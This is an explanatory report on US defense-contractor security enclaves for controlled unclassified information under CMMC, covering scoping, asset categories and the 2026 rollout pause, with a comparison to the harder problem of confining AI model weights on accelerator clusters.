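# Security Enclaves for Controlled Information and the Problem of Confining AI Model Weights

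## Controlled information, its security rules, and model weights

A security enclave is a part of an organisation's computer systems kept separate from the rest so that protected information stays inside it. US defense contractors build enclaves mainly to save money. The government requires them to secure every system that handles certain sensitive but unclassified information, so a contractor that keeps this information on ten machines has far less to secure than one that lets it spread over a thousand. Companies that develop large AI models need to protect their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Whether an enclave works as well for weights as for a contractor's documents depends largely on where each has to go to be used.

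### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is unclassified information that a US law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) takes this definition from federal regulations. It covers information that the government holds and information that a company creates or holds on the government's behalf. The category dates from an executive order of November 2010. Before that, agencies used more than 100 different markings for such material, according to the final rule on contractor cybersecurity (Department of Defense, 2024).

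A small machine shop might make a bracket for a missile. The missile's manufacturer sends the shop an engineering drawing with the bracket's dimensions, alloy and heat treatment. Nobody needs a security clearance to read it, but a foreign state that collected enough such drawings could copy the part or work out its limits, so the government marks the drawing as CUI.

An employee then opens the drawing from an email, a workstation turns it into instructions for a milling machine, a printer makes a paper copy for the shop floor, and the shop forwards the file to another firm for heat treatment. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) classifies these activities as processing, storing or transmitting CUI. *Processing* means using it in any way, including printing it. *Storing* means holding it at rest, whether on a disk, in a component's memory or on paper. *Transmitting*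 means moving it from one asset to another. A machine that does any of the three falls under the security rules.

Contractors can rarely share only the harmless parts of a drawing. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, a report of a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026, describes the testimony of Allison Giddens, co-owner of the precision manufacturer Win-Tech. She said customers often tell her firm to share only what a subcontractor needs, but nobody can redact an engineering drawing without removing details the subcontractor needs to make the part.

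### From the contract clause to the certificate

The duty to protect CUI begins in the contract. Clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's procurement rules, applies to contracts that involve CUI. According to the Department of Defense, the clause requires the contractor to implement a published list of 110 security requirements on the systems it covers. If the contractor keeps CUI with a cloud provider, that provider must meet the government's "Moderate" baseline for cloud security, or an equivalent. The contractor must also impose the same duties on any subcontractor that handles CUI, so the rules also cover the heat-treatment firm in the example.

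The 110 requirements come from Special Publication 800-171, Revision 2, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Most are ordinary good practice. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits private assessors for the Defense Department, identifies four areas as the most useful against real attacks: requiring a second proof of identity at login, giving each user only the access the job requires, logging and monitoring activity, and patching promptly. The contractor writes a system security plan explaining how it meets each requirement, scores itself (110 is a perfect score) and reports the result to the department.

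A companion document, SP 800-172, contains enhanced requirements for protecting CUI that skilled and persistent attackers are likely to target. The Defense Department selected 24 of these requirements for its most sensitive unclassified work.

Neither document provides for anyone to check that contractors comply. For years the department mostly took contractors at their word. By the time of the 2024 rule, its own assessment centre had examined only 357 entities, while the department relies on hundreds of thousands of private companies, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In response to this lack of checking, the department announced a verification programme in 2019, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its first two levels add no security requirements to those that contractors already had.

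| CMMC level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Federal contract information: non-public contract material less sensitive than CUI | 15 basic requirements from the general federal procurement rules | The contractor itself, every year |
| Level 2, self-assessed | CUI | The 110 of SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The contractor itself, every three years |
| Level 2, certified | CUI | The same 110 | An accredited private firm (a "C3PAO"), every three years |
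| Level 3 | CUI that needs stronger protection | The 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | The Defense Department's own assessment centre (DIBCAC), every three years |

A contractor can seek Level 3 only after a private assessor has certified the same systems at Level 2. A contractor that meets at least 80 percent of the Level 2 requirements can receive a conditional status if the gaps are of a permitted kind, but it must close them within 180 days.

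### Where the rollout stands in December 2026

The department planned to bring these checks into contracts in four phases, which are separate from the three levels. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Phase 2, due to begin on 10 November 2026, would use private assessors more widely.

Phase 2 did not begin, because the department suspended it on 13 July 2026 and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* describes a binding memo of 3 September that told contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from open solicitations and existing contracts. Level 3 stopped as well, and National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* says officials may require no more than a Level 1 or Level 2 self-assessment during the suspension. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)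 reported that the task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms in late October. The pause was still in force at the hearing of 18 November, so CMMC enters December 2026 in Phase 1, with contractors assessing themselves.

The department had two reasons for pausing the audits, cost and a shortage of assessors. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told Lopez (2026), in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, that there were too few assessors to do the work by November. On cost, she relied on the federal Small Business Administration. The SBA (2026) estimated that compliance can reach about $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessor, and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. These are high-end figures. The head of a five-person company told the November hearing that his quote for preparation, assessment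 and repairs was just under $200,000. If the two groups of firms in the SBA estimates are roughly similar, about two thirds of the expense remains without an outside assessor, because most of the money goes toward securing the systems. Pausing the audits does little to lower that expense, but a firm can lower it a good deal by having fewer systems to secure.

The Cyber AB objects that self-assessment has already failed once, citing its own self-assessments, which it admits were less rigorous than the outside examinations that followed. It has an interest in this argument because its purpose is to accredit outside examiners, but the department gave much the same reason when it created CMMC.

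The pause does not change the underlying duties. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, the attachment that put the suspension into effect, keeps clause 7012 in force and provides for some government-led assessments alongside the self-assessments. The Justice Department has also continued to enforce the rules, and on 3 November 2026 it announced a $13 million settlement with two aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that the companies had lacked security plans for long periods and had stored engineering and manufacturing documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the required baseline. The government did not identify any theft of data in its allegations.

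Contractors can still seek a Level 2 certificate voluntarily, and The Cyber AB's *Statement on the Department of War's Suspension of CMMC Phase II Requirements* recommends one as a way to win work from larger contractors. The number of contractors that hold one is uncertain. In August 2026, The Cyber AB put it at "approximately 2,000" since early 2025. Earlier counts were lower. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* gives 896 final and 36 conditional certificates in February, and PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update* gives about 1,100 in April. To reach 2,000 by mid-August, assessors would have had to work at more than twice their spring pace. That is possible, since contractors were racing to meet a November deadline until July, but the figure is round and comes from an interested party. The number of certificates can also differ from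 the number of companies, because assessors certify a system and one company may have several, as Elevate Consult's *Cyber AB Town Hall 2026* notes. Probably more than a thousand contractors hold a certificate, and perhaps 2,000 do. Uptake has exceeded the 2024 rule's forecast of 808 third-party assessments over the first two years, but it is still small compared with the 8,350 medium and large entities that the department expected to need a certificate eventually.

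### Weights, accelerators and clusters

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts from roughly random values and repeatedly adjusts them in small steps until the model's outputs fit the training data, so the weights hold what the model has learned. To run the model, a computer converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition. The software that organises this work is small by comparison, and much of it follows published designs, so anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, taken the model. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training it may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing. Someone who steals a missile drawing still needs the alloy,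 machines and skill to make the part, whereas someone who steals weights needs only suitable computers to run the model without the owner's restrictions or retrain it for other purposes. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and others originally developed for video games. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). An accelerator carries out many thousands of multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. The numbers must reach it fast enough for this, so each accelerator has its own very fast memory, which must hold the weights it works with. At 200 gigabytes per chip, the two-terabyte model above needs at least ten accelerators just to hold its weights, with no room left for the data it works on. Developers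 therefore split a large model into portions, called shards, and put one on each chip.

A cluster is a large group of accelerators connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job. Conventional servers feed them data and schedule the work, storage systems hold the training data and saved copies of the weights, and administrators manage the cluster from their own machines. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators or more for weeks or months. Serving it, which means running the finished model for users, can take just as many accelerators, often in several data centres, because each copy of the model can serve only a limited number of people at once.

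### Few places and many places

The defense rules let a contractor save money by confining its CUI to part of its systems. SP 800-171, in a passage that the scoping guide reproduces, permits an organisation to choose particular components for its CUI, isolate them in a separate security domain, and apply the requirements only there. CMMC's asset categories build on this by sorting equipment according to whether it can handle CUI or helps to protect it. The Cyber AB takes this approach with its own CUI, which it keeps in a dedicated enclave in a Microsoft cloud service for government work. At the November hearing, two small-business witnesses wanted to extend the idea to secure online environments where suppliers could work on sensitive files without building their own systems to store them. Giddens thought this would help up to a point, because a machinist still needs the printed drawing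 at the machine. However, a machine shop can usually list the places where its drawings have to be.

An AI developer has much less freedom to concentrate its weights on a few machines. Accelerators must hold the weights in memory while they work, and the developer buys more accelerators so that more can work at once. Removing the weights from nine chips in ten would make them easier to guard but would also remove most of the computing power that makes the model useful. The likely attackers are also formidable. RAND, a US research organisation, has defined five security levels for weights, and the highest is defined against a priority operation by one of the most capable states. Whether the law would treat particular weights as CUI is a separate matter. A contractor must confine its drawings to an enclave small enough to defend, and the developer faces the same problem with its weights on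 a far larger scale. If the developer cannot reduce the number of chips, it can restrict how much data leaves the enclave, so that a thief inside cannot carry the weights out in any reasonable time. It can also keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, so that a copy taken anywhere else is useless.

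## How a contractor draws the boundary of an enclave

A contractor can use an enclave because SP 800-171 lets it isolate its CUI in a separate security domain and apply the requirements only to that domain. A security domain is a group of components that run under one security policy, with controls on what passes in and out. NIST allows this isolation so that the contractor can protect the CUI adequately without raising security across the whole company beyond what its own business needs.

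The contractor must decide where the boundary runs before an assessment begins. The assessment scope is usually a little larger than the enclave because it also includes anything outside the enclave that protects it, such as a company-wide system that collects security logs. When bidding for a contract, the company must identify every assessed system it will use for the work. According to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it may not handle the contract's CUI on any other system.

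### Physical and logical separation

The Department of Defense recognises two ways of isolating the domain, and a contractor can combine them. Under physical separation, the enclave has no wired or wireless connection to anything else, so people must carry data across by hand, for example on a USB drive. Under logical separation, the two sides are connected, but software or network equipment prevents data from moving between them. The department's examples are firewalls, routers, virtual private networks (VPNs) and virtual local area networks (VLANs). A VPN carries traffic between approved machines through a private tunnel across a shared network. A VLAN divides the machines on one set of switches into groups that behave as if each had its own switches.

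Physical separation is easier to prove than logical separation, but it is harder to work with because the enclave needs its own servers, printers and network equipment, and staff must carry in every software update. A firm that exchanges files with its customers every day will usually find logical separation more practical. It then has to leave a few approved routes open through the firewall, and most of the difficulty is in controlling them.

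An assessor needs a reason to believe that the equipment outside the boundary cannot handle CUI. The department requires no inventory or other paperwork for that equipment and prescribes no form of proof, but the contractor must be ready to justify leaving it out. With physical separation, an assessor can look for cables and wireless adapters. With logical separation, the contractor can show the firewall's rules, match them to the network diagram, and try to open an enclave folder from an office laptop while the assessor watches. A written rule against saving drawings on office laptops would not be enough. Laptops that could hold CUI stay in scope even if policy and practice keep it off them, although assessors check them less closely.

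While CMMC is in its first phase, the assessor is usually the contractor's own employee, perhaps the one who designed the boundary. A mistake could therefore go unnoticed until the government sends its own assessors or the contractor seeks a certificate.

### Moving the work into the enclave

A hypothetical firm of 400 people makes machined assemblies. Thirty of them need access to CUI: 18 engineers, four buyers and contract staff, and eight machinists and inspectors. The firm currently has one office network, which carries its drawings like any other file.

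The firm first traces where CUI enters, moves, is stored and leaves. Drawings arrive through a customer's web portal, as email attachments and, in a few cases, on paper. A buyer forwards them to the engineers, who use them to produce new models and machining instructions that can also be CUI. Copies are stored on the shared drive, in mailboxes, on phones that synchronise with those mailboxes, and in the nightly backup. The firm sends some copies to the heat-treatment company and throws others away on old disks. CUI is therefore likely to be on more machines than those of the 30 people who need it.

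The tracing depends on knowing which files are CUI, and customers often make this hard to tell. MeriTalk reported that witnesses at the November hearing said inconsistent markings can lead a company to secure an entire data package when only a small part needs protection. Giddens asked for a way for subcontractors to put such questions directly to the government and get an answer by a set deadline. The department's task force has also considered clearer marking and clearer explanations of which systems need protection, according to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of press reports by the security firm Hive Systems. These were still only options at the end of October 2026. Until the guidance improves, a cautious firm will treat doubtful files as CUI, which makes its enclave bigger than necessary.

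Next the firm chooses where to put the enclave. It could rent one from a cloud provider that meets the government's Moderate baseline, but this firm builds its own in a locked server room. It also decides which of the 110 requirements the enclave will meet by itself and which it will inherit from company-wide measures that already satisfy them. If a central IT group runs anti-malware software for all 400 employees, for instance, the enclave can rely on it. The department then counts the software, its management server and the staff who maintain it as potentially in scope, but not everything else the IT group does. If something in the enclave stops a company-wide measure from working there, the firm has to meet the requirement another way.

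The 30 employees must then be able to do their whole job inside the enclave. An engineer whose design software is in the enclave but whose quotation spreadsheet is on the office network will eventually copy dimensions from one to the other. The firm therefore gives the employees remote desktops with the design, purchasing and inspection software they need, and a separate mailbox for receiving customers' drawings. It also puts the machine tools that cut controlled parts on a subnetwork behind the enclave's firewalls.

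The firm has to close the old routes at the same time. It gives customers the new address, sets its ordinary mail system to hold attachments with CUI markings, and blocks the enclave's machines from writing to USB drives. It also has to clear out old copies, because a file server or backup with last year's drawings still stores CUI, whatever the firm plans to do with it.

A printed drawing is still CUI, so the eight machinists and inspectors use a printer inside the enclave and lock the drawings away after use. A supplier that receives CUI only on paper does not need an outside CMMC assessment, because the Department of War considers the risk lower, but it still has to protect the paper. Before the supplier scans or photographs a drawing, the computer that will receive the image must meet any applicable CMMC assessment requirements. The firm could therefore send its heat-treatment supplier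 a printed drawing, as long as nobody there scans or photographs it.

Finally, the firm lists all in-scope assets in an inventory, explains in its system security plan how it treats them, and draws a network diagram of the assessment scope. The plan does not have to name each machine, but a contractor without an up-to-date plan gets no score, because the department considers the assessment impossible to complete.

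### Counting the machines

The table shows how many of the invented firm's assets are in scope if it leaves CUI on its office network and how many if it builds the enclave. Each virtual desktop counts as one asset, although several share a physical server.

| Equipment in scope | Whole firm | Enclave with remote desktops |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops and workstations | 400 | 0 |
| Virtual desktops | 0 | 30 |
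| Servers | 25 | 6 |
| Security and administration systems | 5 | 3 |
| Switches, wireless access points and firewalls | 55 | 4 |
| Printers and scanners | 35 | 2 |
| Networked machine tools and measuring machines | 20 | 5 |
| **Total** | **540** | **50** |

Of the enclave's six servers, three run the virtual desktops, one stores files, one stores backups and one handles logins. The three security systems are outside the enclave and also serve the rest of the firm, but they are in scope because the enclave depends on them.

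The enclave cuts the count by about nine tenths, but costs would fall by less. Even without an enclave, not all 540 assets would have to meet all 110 requirements, because CMMC is less strict about some kinds of equipment. With an enclave, the firm still has to meet every requirement, and it also has to pay for servers and remote-desktop software that it did not need before. Much of the work of writing policies and keeping records is the same for 50 machines as for 540.

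Remote desktops are not the main reason the count falls. If the firm gave each of the 30 employees a second laptop for use only inside the enclave, it could drop the 30 virtual desktops and their three servers and would have 47 assets in scope. Remote desktops mainly help by keeping the drawings in the server room, so that losing a laptop doesn't mean losing the drawings. Employees can also keep using one computer for everything, which makes them less likely to work around the enclave.

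### The laptop in front of a remote desktop

With a remote desktop, also called virtual desktop infrastructure (VDI), an employee's programs run, and files are stored, on a server. The employee's laptop sends keystrokes and mouse movements to the server and receives pictures of the screen. The Department of Defense considers the laptop outside the assessment scope if it is configured to allow no CUI through except in this keyboard, video and mouse traffic. Someone has to verify the configuration, because many remote-desktop products allow much more by default.

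In its 2026 answers, the Department of War requires contractors to disable features that keep temporary copies of data on the laptop or connect the virtual desktop to the laptop's disks and printers. Contractors must disable these features on the server, where the laptop's user cannot turn them back on. The server must also block copying and pasting, file transfers and screenshots. Users must log in with a second proof of identity that is separate from the laptop, such as a hardware token that generates one-time passwords. Contractors must limit access to authorised users and permitted locations.

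In the invented firm, a single wrong setting could undo the whole saving. If an administrator allowed employees to save files from the virtual desktop to their laptops, the 30 laptops would count as CUI assets, raising the total from 50 to 80. Those laptops share the office network with 370 other laptops and the office servers, which would no longer be separated from CUI assets. The firm could no longer justify leaving those machines out of scope, and the total would exceed the original 540 because it would also include the virtual desktops and their servers.

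Even a correct configuration leaves some risk. The laptop has to hold an image of the drawing to display it, and malware that controls the laptop could record that image and the employee's keystrokes. The server's settings cannot reliably prevent this, and they cannot stop someone from photographing the screen. The department has accepted this risk because an intruder on the laptop can see only what the employee opens, one screen at a time, whereas an intruder on a machine with file access could copy the whole folder in minutes.

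### Encrypted CUI

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. If a drawing is CUI, the Department of War treats the encrypted version as CUI too, because CUI remains controlled until the government formally lifts the control. Whether a machine is in scope depends on whether it stores the encrypted file or only passes it along.

A cloud provider that stores CUI must meet the Moderate baseline or its equivalent, even if the files are encrypted. The department added this answer in November 2025, and it surprised many contractors. Snodgrass (2025) wrote in *CMMC Update* that contractors had commonly encrypted their files and sent them to an off-site backup service, and that people in the field had generally considered this fine as long as the service could not get the key. By the department's reasoning, a backup server on the invented firm's own office network would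 also be in scope, even if it held only encrypted drawings.

Internet carriers are treated differently. XQ and Meerkat's *New CMMC Rule* reports that the 2024 rule leaves a common carrier's system out of scope as long as the CUI stays properly encrypted throughout transit. In its answers, the department likewise accepts risks for encrypted data on carriers' networks that it would not accept for readable data. The paper also claims that any system that stores encrypted CUI is out of scope, but XQ sells encryption products, and the department's answer on cloud storage contradicts the claim.

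Experts disagreed about whether the scope should include the contractor's own network equipment between the carrier and the enclave. Many contractors had left out their switches and wireless networks because CUI passed through them only in encrypted form. Snodgrass said that after the November answers, some certified assessors began to treat every device except a common carrier's as a CUI asset, a reading she thought too broad. Summit 7's *How the DoW Tells Us to Scope Encrypted CUI* similarly concluded that the scope must include any network that contains encrypted CUI.

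The Department of War addresses the dispute in two of its current answers. It says that encryption cannot create logical separation by itself, because it keeps data secret without stopping the data from moving. But an enclave without its own internet connection may send properly encrypted CUI through the company's network equipment without bringing that equipment into scope, if something else separates the enclave from the company network. Summit 7 is right that encryption is not separation, but its conclusion about networks is broader than the department's. In the invented firm, the firewalls provide the separation, so encrypted drawings can cross the office switches on their way to a customer.

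The department does not explain why it is stricter about storage than about carriers. One likely reason is that a stored copy may sit on a provider's disks for years, during which someone could steal the key. Risk alone cannot explain the difference, though, because an eavesdropper could record encrypted traffic and keep it just as long. Practicality probably matters too, since a contractor can choose its backup provider but cannot assess every carrier between itself and its customer.

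Before disposing of an encrypted disk, a contractor can destroy the key so that nobody can read the data again. The department accepts this method, called cryptographic erasure, if the contractor follows NIST's guidelines for cleaning storage media. The enclave still has to hold readable data, because an ordinary workstation must decrypt a drawing before an engineer can work on it.

### When a boundary change requires a new assessment

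An assessment is valid only for the scope the assessor examined. The Department of Defense requires a new assessment after a significant change to the architecture or boundary, such as a network expansion or merger. Adding or removing equipment inside the existing boundary does not require one if the change follows the security plan. The contractor covers such changes in its yearly affirmation, in which a senior "affirming official" confirms that the company still complies.

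Many changes fall between a new laptop and a merger. The Department of War considers a single definition of "significant" impractical and leaves the decision to the affirming official, who bears the legal and contractual risk of getting it wrong. The department does set one clear rule, which is that a contractor needs a new assessment if a change brings in a requirement that did not apply at the last one, because nobody has checked that requirement. The department's example is adding Wi-Fi to a system that had none. Replacing a firewall with a newer one that is at least as secure counts as routine upkeep.

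In its third example, a company merges a Windows environment into a Linux one. If both already have a CMMC status, the combined system may keep the lower of the two. If the Windows environment has none, the company needs a new assessment, since no assessor has looked at the Windows machines or their security tools. In general, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the change brings in systems, configurations or tools that an assessment has not yet covered.

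By this standard, the invented firm could add a 31st virtual desktop built like the others without a new assessment. Moving all the desktops from its server room to a cloud provider would introduce a new security design and probably require a new assessment. In either case, the firm should analyse the change before making it, record any temporary risks during the work, and update the security plan afterwards. If the firm finds a risk that the plan does not cover, the department regards the change as probably significant.

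This arrangement gives the affirming official some reason to call a change minor, since a new assessment costs money. But the company is reassessed every three years, and the next assessment will cover how it handled its changes. A company that departed from its plan could fail.

### Do enclaves leak?

Critics of enclaves doubt that people will keep controlled work inside them. Customers email whatever address they remember, and an engineer in a hurry sends a drawing the quickest way. Drawings may then end up outside the boundary shown on the network diagram. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026) reports that IEH Corporation, which makes connectors for missile systems such as Patriot, disclosed that a phishing attack had compromised an employee's mailbox in August 2026. The attacker could reach purchase orders, engineering documents and possibly export-controlled technical data, although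 the company found no evidence that anyone had taken data out. The account does not mention whether IEH had an enclave, but an enclave would not have protected any drawing left in that mailbox.

Critics also worry that a company that spends its security budget on the 50 assets in scope may neglect everything else. In the invented firm that is more than 500 machines, including all 400 laptops, and a criminal who locks them can halt production even if the enclave keeps the missile drawings secret. According to Secureframe, Davies, the department's chief information officer, urged contractors at a conference in August to protect the controllers, workstations and production systems that determine whether they can deliver.

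Defenders of enclaves can answer the first point by arguing that misplaced files are harder to find without one. The invented firm would have to guard 400 mailboxes in which a drawing might legitimately appear, and a misplaced drawing would look like any other attachment. If the firm has an enclave, any drawing in an ordinary mailbox is plainly a mistake, and the firm can search for such mistakes automatically when customers have marked their files. It can also watch 50 machines much more closely than 540. This answer works only if employees can do their whole job inside the enclave, because a firm that moves the files but leaves the daily work outside will get the leaks that critics predict.

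The second point is harder to answer, because CMMC exists to protect the government's information, not the contractor's ability to produce. If the office network handles federal contract information, it must still meet the 15 basic requirements of Level 1, and the firm assesses it separately. Those requirements are minimal for a factory that the military depends on, and a sensible owner would exceed them for the sake of the business. Applying all 110 requirements to the whole firm would help, but many small suppliers could not afford it.

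An enclave therefore suits the invented firm mainly because only 30 of its 400 people need CUI. If 300 needed it every day, the enclave would cover most of the company and save the firm little.

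## The CMMC asset categories and the test for each

The invented firm's enclave reduced the number of assets in scope to 50. How closely an assessor would examine each one depends on which of five categories it belongs to. Section 170.19 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), sets out the categories for Level 2. An "asset" can be anything of value to the organisation, including people, software and buildings.

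| Category | Test | Example in the invented firm | What the assessor checks at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI asset | Processes, stores or transmits CUI | Virtual desktops, file server, printers | All 110 requirements |
| Security protection asset | Provides security functions to the assessed environment | Login server, log server | The requirements relevant to those functions |
| Contractor risk managed asset | Could handle CUI, but policy, procedures and practices keep CUI off it | None, because the firm separated its office network | The security plan, plus a limited check if there are doubts |
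| Specialized asset | Can handle CUI, belongs to a listed type, and cannot be fully secured | Milling machines | The security plan only |
| Out-of-scope asset | Cannot handle CUI, or is separated from the assets that do, and gives them no protection | Office laptops | Nothing |

By these tests the firm has 41 CUI assets: the 30 virtual desktops, five of the six servers, the two printers, and the four switches and firewalls, which carry readable drawings. The login server and the three security systems are security protection assets, and the five machine tools and measuring machines are specialized assets.

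Assets in all four in-scope categories belong in the inventory, the security plan and the network diagram, so the paperwork barely differs between them. For specialized assets, the plan must also show that the contractor manages them under its own risk-based security policies. For the other three categories, the contractor must be prepared for an assessment against the Level 2 requirements, even if the assessor will probably only read the plan.

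### "Process, store, or transmit"

The department's definitions of these words cover more than opening, saving and sending files. Processing includes generating CUI, so when an engineer creates a controlled model on her workstation, the workstation becomes a CUI asset, even if nobody has marked the file yet. Transmitting includes physical transport, such as carrying a USB drive to another building.

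Storing includes holding data "in system component memory", a phrase used in both the Level 2 guide and the regulation's definitions, reproduced in eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions*. To open a drawing, a computer copies it into memory, its short-term workspace, and the copy normally disappears when the power goes off. A machine can therefore store CUI even if it has no disk or never saves anything, and the definition sets no minimum time. An engineer's workstation would be a CUI asset anyway, because opening a file is processing. The wording matters more for equipment that holds data nobody has opened on it, such as a printer with jobs waiting, and it will matter for AI accelerators, which keep model weights in memory.

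DoD's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 3* (2024) omits memory from its examples of storage. The omission probably has no effect, since the regulation's definition applies to all three levels.

The definition, read literally, would also cover a laptop used to view a remote desktop, because the laptop holds an image of the drawing in memory. A properly configured laptop is out of scope only because the regulation expressly exempts it.

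The regulation also defines a CUI asset in two ways. Its table of categories covers assets that process, store or transmit CUI, while its definitions cover assets that *can* do so. The wider definition would include the risk managed and specialized categories, which consist of assets that can handle CUI, so the table's version has to be the one used at Level 2. TrustedSec's *CMMC Scope*, a guide by a firm that advises contractors, calls the regulations and scoping guides "occasionally self-contradictory", and this seems to be an example.

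### Tools that protect the enclave

A log server collects records of logins, file access and network traffic from other machines so that staff can spot an intrusion. It is a security protection asset even if it never receives a drawing and is on a separate network, because the enclave relies on it to meet the logging and monitoring requirements.

Assessors look at such tools because an attacker can use them to reach CUI. An attacker who controls the log server can delete the evidence of a break-in, and one who controls the anti-malware management server may be able to install programs on every machine that runs the anti-malware software.

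The data in these tools also needs protection. The department calls it security protection data and gives four examples: the configuration of a protective tool, log files, information about the settings or weaknesses of in-scope assets, and passwords that give access to those assets. This data doesn't have to be CUI, but an attacker could use a list of unpatched machines to choose where to start. Storage for old logs is also in scope, even if it is offline or with a cloud provider.

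The Department of Defense's examples of security protection assets include people, such as network administrators and security consultants, and buildings, such as shared data centres and the contractor's own offices. The assessor applies only the requirements relevant to what the asset does. For a log server these would probably include the rules on who may log in and how the firm protects its logs, but not the rule on putting CUI labels on storage media.

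Suppose an administrator keeps copies of the enclave's firewall settings on the office file server. The server does nothing to protect the enclave, so it arguably fails the test. However, the files would help an attacker as much there as on the firewall, and an outside company that held them for the firm would be in scope. Moving the copies into the enclave would be safer than arguing that the server is out of scope.

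The definition also has no obvious stopping point. The log server is part of the assessed environment, so on a literal reading, a firewall that protects only that server is also a security protection asset, and so is whatever protects that firewall. A contractor can shorten this chain by putting the enclave's protective tools inside the enclave, although it may then need a second set for the rest of the company.

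### Machines that policy keeps away from CUI

The invented firm has no contractor risk managed assets, but it would have many if it had kept one network for everyone. A sales manager's laptop on the same network as the engineers' workstations could receive a drawing. The firm could forbid this in writing, deny her access to the drawings folder and train her colleagues not to email drawings to her. If those measures work, the laptop is a contractor risk managed asset, and the firm doesn't have to separate it from the engineers' machines.

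The assessor starts with the security plan. If it documents the arrangement well enough, the assessor goes no further. If the documents or other findings raise questions, the assessor may make a limited check of the laptop against the CMMC requirements, but the check must not materially increase the length or cost of the assessment.

A laptop on which someone has saved a single drawing is a harder case. While the file is there, the laptop stores CUI and is a CUI asset, whatever the policy says. Deleting the file could return it to the risk managed category, but the firm would need to show that the lapse was isolated, because the test depends on practices as well as written rules. If an assessor found drawings on several such laptops, the firm could hardly claim that its policy kept CUI off the rest.

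### Equipment that cannot be fully secured

A milling machine may have a controller whose operating system no longer receives updates, and anti-malware software might interfere with its timing. It still needs the machining instructions, which can be CUI. The specialized category exists for equipment like this, and the department limits it to particular types:

- operational technology, meaning programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical things, such as machine tools and building systems
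- networked devices such as smart lights and smoke detectors (the "Internet of Things"), and their industrial equivalents
- equipment that the government owns or leases, or that the contractor acquired to government specifications
- restricted information systems, which a contractor configures to government requirements in support of a contract, such as a replica of a system already in military use
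- test equipment, such as oscilloscopes and power meters, with its associated computer parts

At Level 2 the assessor reviews how the plan says the contractor manages these assets and does not test them against the other requirements. If full compliance is not feasible, the contractor can record an "enduring exception" in the plan and does not need a plan of action to remove it. (At Level 1, specialized assets are outside the assessment altogether.)

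An ordinary Windows computer that runs a measuring machine is harder to classify. The regulation defines specialized assets only by type, and the computer qualifies as an associated part of test equipment. But the category table adds that a specialized asset can't be fully secured, and a supported Windows computer can usually take updates and anti-malware software. The firm has an incentive to call the computer specialized, because the assessor would then only review its documentation. The better reading is that the measuring machine is specialized and the computer is a CUI asset, unless the manufacturer's software prevents the firm from securing it.

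### Equipment outside the scope

To be out of scope, an asset must be unable to handle CUI, either by its nature or because of the separation described earlier, and it must not protect assets that handle it. The office laptops pass both tests, but the log server fails the second however well the firm separates it.

An office network switch can be in or out of scope, depending on how the firm uses it. If it only carries encrypted drawings between the enclave's firewall and the internet, the department leaves it out of scope. If the firm also uses it to separate the enclave's traffic from the office's with a VLAN, the switch helps protect the enclave and becomes a security protection asset.

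Some devices inside a contractor's own boundary pass only encrypted CUI. Snodgrass suggests asking whether such a device can decrypt the traffic, and then whether the network allows movement from it to assets with readable CUI. If the answer to both is no, she considers the device out of scope. Assessors disagree, so she advises contractors to settle such points with a prospective assessor.

### How to classify an unfamiliar device

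The following order of questions fits the regulation's definitions, though the regulation does not require any particular order. It applies once the contractor has set aside the two exceptions already mentioned, for remote-desktop laptops and for company network equipment that only carries encrypted CUI.

1. Does the device process, store or transmit CUI, including in memory, on paper or in encrypted form? If it does, it is a CUI asset, unless it belongs to one of the listed types and cannot be fully secured, in which case it is a specialized asset.
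2. If it does not handle CUI, does it help to protect the assessed environment? If so, it is a security protection asset.
3. If it does neither, could CUI reach it? If the device is incapable of handling CUI, or separation prevents CUI from getting there, it is out of scope.
4. If CUI could reach it, does it belong to a listed type, and is it impossible to secure fully? If so, it is a specialized asset.
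5. Otherwise, do policy, procedures and practices keep CUI off it? If they do, it is a contractor risk managed asset. If they do not, the contractor should separate it or treat it as a CUI asset.

Some devices, such as the enclave's firewalls, both handle CUI and protect other assets. Asking first whether a device handles CUI gives these devices the stricter treatment.

The enclave's backup server is a CUI asset because it stores copies of drawings, even if they are encrypted. A server that backs up only the log server's records is best treated as a security protection asset, because it holds security protection data and helps the firm recover its defences. A server that backs up only the sales department's files could be out of scope on a separated office network. On a shared network, it would be a contractor risk managed asset, provided the firm kept drawings out of the sales folders.

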